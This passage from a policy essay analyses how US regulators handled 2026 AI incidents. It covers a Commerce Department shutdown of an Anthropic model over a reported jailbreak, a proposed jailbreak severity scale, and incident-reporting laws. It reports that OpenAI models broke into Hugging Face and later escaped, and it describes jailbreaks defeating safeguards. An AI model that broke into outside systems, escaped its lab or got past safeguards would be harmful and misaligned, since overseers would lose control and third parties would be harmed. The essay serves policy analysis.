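- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials and Anthropic had argued over these same points on June 12 with no agreed way to settle them.

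The settlement did not specify what would bring the controls back. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The commitments bound only Anthropic, although a flaw like the one Amazon reported could appear in any lab's model.

### Two readings of the June letter

The June letter looks like a clear case of threat rigidity, because officials alarmed by a new kind of danger used a tool they knew. The Commerce Department had sent similar private letters to control chip exports, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the use of such a letter against a model unprecedented. The department had advised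 companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

Export controls also seem to have shaped how officials defined the problem. They keep technology from foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The letter's terms would not have prevented this. Such a user was blocked because Anthropic could not check nationality, an effect nobody had designed into the order.

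Few people had to agree to the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee there had been no interagency review. Ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but letters of this kind don't need their approval. The office of Representative Liccardo had already asked, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had skipped a review and public notice that the law requires for emerging technologies.

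Kessler's testimony also supports a more favorable reading. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Officials had heard from at least six companies and talked with Anthropic for hours, so they had access to contrary opinions. They stopped access about a day after the first warning and reversed the order once they had a fix. In return, they got a stronger safeguard and a promise of quicker warnings. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, waiting through a week of meetings could have allowed serious harm.

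Whether the gamble was reasonable depends on what the jailbreak added to attackers' abilities. Officials should shut a model down if:

chance that attackers use the jailbreak × extra damage they could then do > cost of the shutdown

Suppose regulators see a 2% chance of $20 billion in extra damage. The expected loss is $400 million, which would justify a shutdown that costs $250 million. But if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, the extra damage may be only $1 billion, which would reduce the expected loss to $20 million.

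Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the models could check it. CAISI could probably have run the same prompts on a few rival models that Friday afternoon. No public account shows whether it did, so for now the speed of the response is easier to defend than the evidence for it.

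The letter was also only partly responsible for the terms. Anthropic had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach in the June 2 order, and it said its commitments combined existing work with new proposals. The classifier and the severity scale are easier to trace to the shutdown. The terms also had drawbacks. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government. European politicians told their governments to stop depending on models that Washington could switch off.

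Some critics suspected another motive. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. If he was wrong, the episode is weaker evidence of how regulators react to a technical threat, because they may have acted against a company they already distrusted.

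The episode also showed a limit of testing before release. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, but Amazon reported a way around them two days after the public release. However serious that workaround was, officials needed a routine for handling warnings that arrive after a launch, and the June 2 order mostly dealt with the period before one.

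### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26 and to the public on July 9, after talks about its safeguards. A person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had told Axios that the government now had "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to agreeing in July, when he told Congress that labs knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

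The rules for that route were due on August 1. Spencer Fane wrote that the government missed the deadline, but a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished on time. Officials would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so nobody outside the government can check the claim. Trump had classified the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself.

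Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that many smaller labs did not know which models it covered or who would count as a trusted partner. A start-up can't budget for a 30-day review if it doesn't know whether its next model will need one.

### The gentler reaction to the break-ins

The government reacted much less forcefully when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. That intrusion was confirmed, but it led mainly to letters and, two months later, voluntary promises. The earlier jailbreak had led to a shutdown within about a day, even though it was disputed and had no confirmed victim.

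Part of the explanation may be that officials had a tool for the June problem but not for the July one. Export controls restrict who can get a technology, but the models that entered Hugging Face were being used by their own maker, and one had never left the lab. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI rules do not cover models used inside the companies that build them. An organization that first tries its most practised response may do very little when it has none for the problem it faces.

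On August 3, five senators complained about both episodes in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). According to CyberScoop's summary, they thought the government had alternated between passivity and overreach. They asked nine questions, including which officials decide that a model is dangerous, under what law, and how a company can appeal, and they wanted answers within 30 days. The questions show how little Congress knew about a power it had delegated.

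All five senators on the letter were Democrats, though Spencer Fane called it bipartisan. Republicans were worried too. On August 5, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models, citing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). His question was probably more useful than theirs for preventing another break-in.

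In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group ARI asked the administration to publish the framework so Congress could use it in writing a law (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

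The accord at least addresses the right part of the problem. Internal controls determine whether a test has internet access and who responds to an alert, and failures in both areas led to the summer's break-ins. On December 3, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Board reviews also have a January deadline, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

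Under this schedule, companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are final. The auditors could use that month to point out requirements that are too vague to check, but a lab could also use it to pick the firm that seems least demanding.

### Who has to report an incident

Incident-reporting laws require companies to report rather than relying on them to volunteer. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's reporting duty took effect with its rules on general-purpose models. The EU deadlines below come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

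| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; other catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | Death, serious harm to health, property or rights, disrupted infrastructure; under the code, serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
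| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. It may have met the European one, since the code covers serious cyberattacks, although the involvement of an unreleased model makes this debatable. A law aimed at catastrophes will leave most near misses unreported, even though studying them could help prevent catastrophes. But if labs had to report every blocked request to an unapproved website, officials would receive thousands of reports and read few of them. California could ask for prompt reports of any unauthorized entry into an outside system and a yearly count of lesser events.

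California exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Other labs may need more detail than a summary gives. Anonymity works less well than in aviation because there are so few leading labs that readers could probably guess which company had 10,000 agents running at once.

Congress might also end the experiment early. Spencer Fane describes a 269-page bipartisan draft bill, released two days after the June 2 order, that would require large AI developers to publish safety information and submit to independent verification, but would suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. The effect on learning depends on whether the federal law includes a reporting duty at least as strong as California's.

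### Auditors and a FINRA for AI

Kahn and Forlini cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a standards body for advanced AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar body that labs would join voluntarily at first. Membership would become mandatory once the safety assessments had proved reliable.

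A private body could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and could update a test without waiting for Congress. It would also survive a change of administration more easily than a letter from the Commerce Secretary. Like INPO in nuclear power, FINRA is backed by a federal regulator. The SEC oversees it, and most brokers must join to do business with the public.

The obvious danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of the people who are supposed to police it. In finance, for example, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police dealers who had coordinated prices on the Nasdaq stock market. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm provides most of its funding, but an AI body might have six important members, any of which could threaten to leave.

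Defenders of the idea can answer that the SEC investigated the failure in 1996 and the association had to reorganize. The remedy for capture is therefore a public agency that can inspect the private body, overrule it and compel companies to join. The United States has no such agency for AI yet. CAISI tests models but lacks the SEC's power to punish. Without that kind of oversight, a FINRA for AI would be the weakest version of the proposal and the easiest for companies to accept.

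Auditors raise the same problem. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) who would audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is a good one. After Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms. A lab that hires, pays and can dismiss its auditor has power over it similar to Enron's. Requiring auditors to report serious findings to a government body as well as to the lab would reduce that power considerably.

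Officials who want secrecy have a reasonable argument for some of it. If the hacking test were public, labs would know what to train for, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears. Schools keep exam questions secret but still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal. The White House could do much the same, leaving out the pass mark if it has to stay classified.

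The hardest objection to answer may be that regulators' powers are weak. California's maximum fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The EU's maximum is much more serious at 3% of annual revenue, which would be about $1.2 billion at OpenAI's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. But even a small fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to insist on a report, and a report on file makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody knew.

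### Advice written a month before Mythos

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues advise on using an AI crisis to improve international rules. They argue that competition between the United States and China makes serious agreement almost impossible in ordinary times, but that a crisis might briefly change that. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

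They recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. Government AI institutes should have a formal role in a crisis, money for that role, and conditions written in advance for using emergency powers. Governments should also explain a crisis without causing panic, keep private channels open between rival countries' officials and experts, and prepare technical ways to shut down or repair models. Labs hold most of the information and should have trusted ways to share it.

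The June shutdown illustrates why conditions agreed in advance would help. CAISI had experts, but no public rule set out what finding would justify a shutdown or who had to be consulted first. With the severity scale Anthropic later proposed, officials could have written a rule such as "suspend access if a jailbreak gives attackers abilities that no widely available model provides". They and Anthropic might still have disagreed, but a technical team could have tested their claims in an afternoon.

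The advice carries a risk, because an agency with an emergency power and a trained staff has a new dominant response and may start to see emergencies that fit it. Wilkinson and colleagues want democratic accountability for this reason. An automatic expiry date would also help, as it did with the stock market's first circuit breakers. The examples Wilkinson and colleagues use have the same weakness as those in *Policy Shock*, since most are famous crises. No event in 2026 had yet led to the kind of international agreement they hope for, and the clearest foreign reaction to the June shutdown was a wish to depend less on the United States.

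### Regulators on the four tests

American officials gained information from the 2026 shocks but shared little of it. They were promised earlier access to models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, and through the clearinghouse they could see software flaws that no single company would see. Congress, smaller labs and the public could not read the rules. That matters for learning as well as fairness, because outsiders can't point out mistakes in rules they haven't seen.

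Control moved to a few people in June and had not clearly moved back by December. Lutnick lifted the restrictions but kept the power to restore them and stated no criteria for doing so. The NSA director decides in secret which models the framework covers. Italy's privacy authority handled this better in 2023 because its president could act alone for a short time but needed his board to confirm the order.

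The European rules for model makers are the most novel of these responses and the June letter is the least, even though lawyers found the letter unusual. It used new legal reasoning to continue the old habit of keeping dangerous technology from foreigners. The accord is newer in substance than the letter because it concerns what labs do with models before release. It is also the easiest to abandon, since a company can leave by announcing that it has better procedures of its own.

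None of these measures has yet been shown to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had another escape in September, more than three months after the June order and nine days before the accord. The first real evidence may come in 2027, if an auditor finds a serious weakness in a lab's controls shortly before a planned release. It will matter a great deal whether the lab delays the model and whether anyone outside the lab finds out why.
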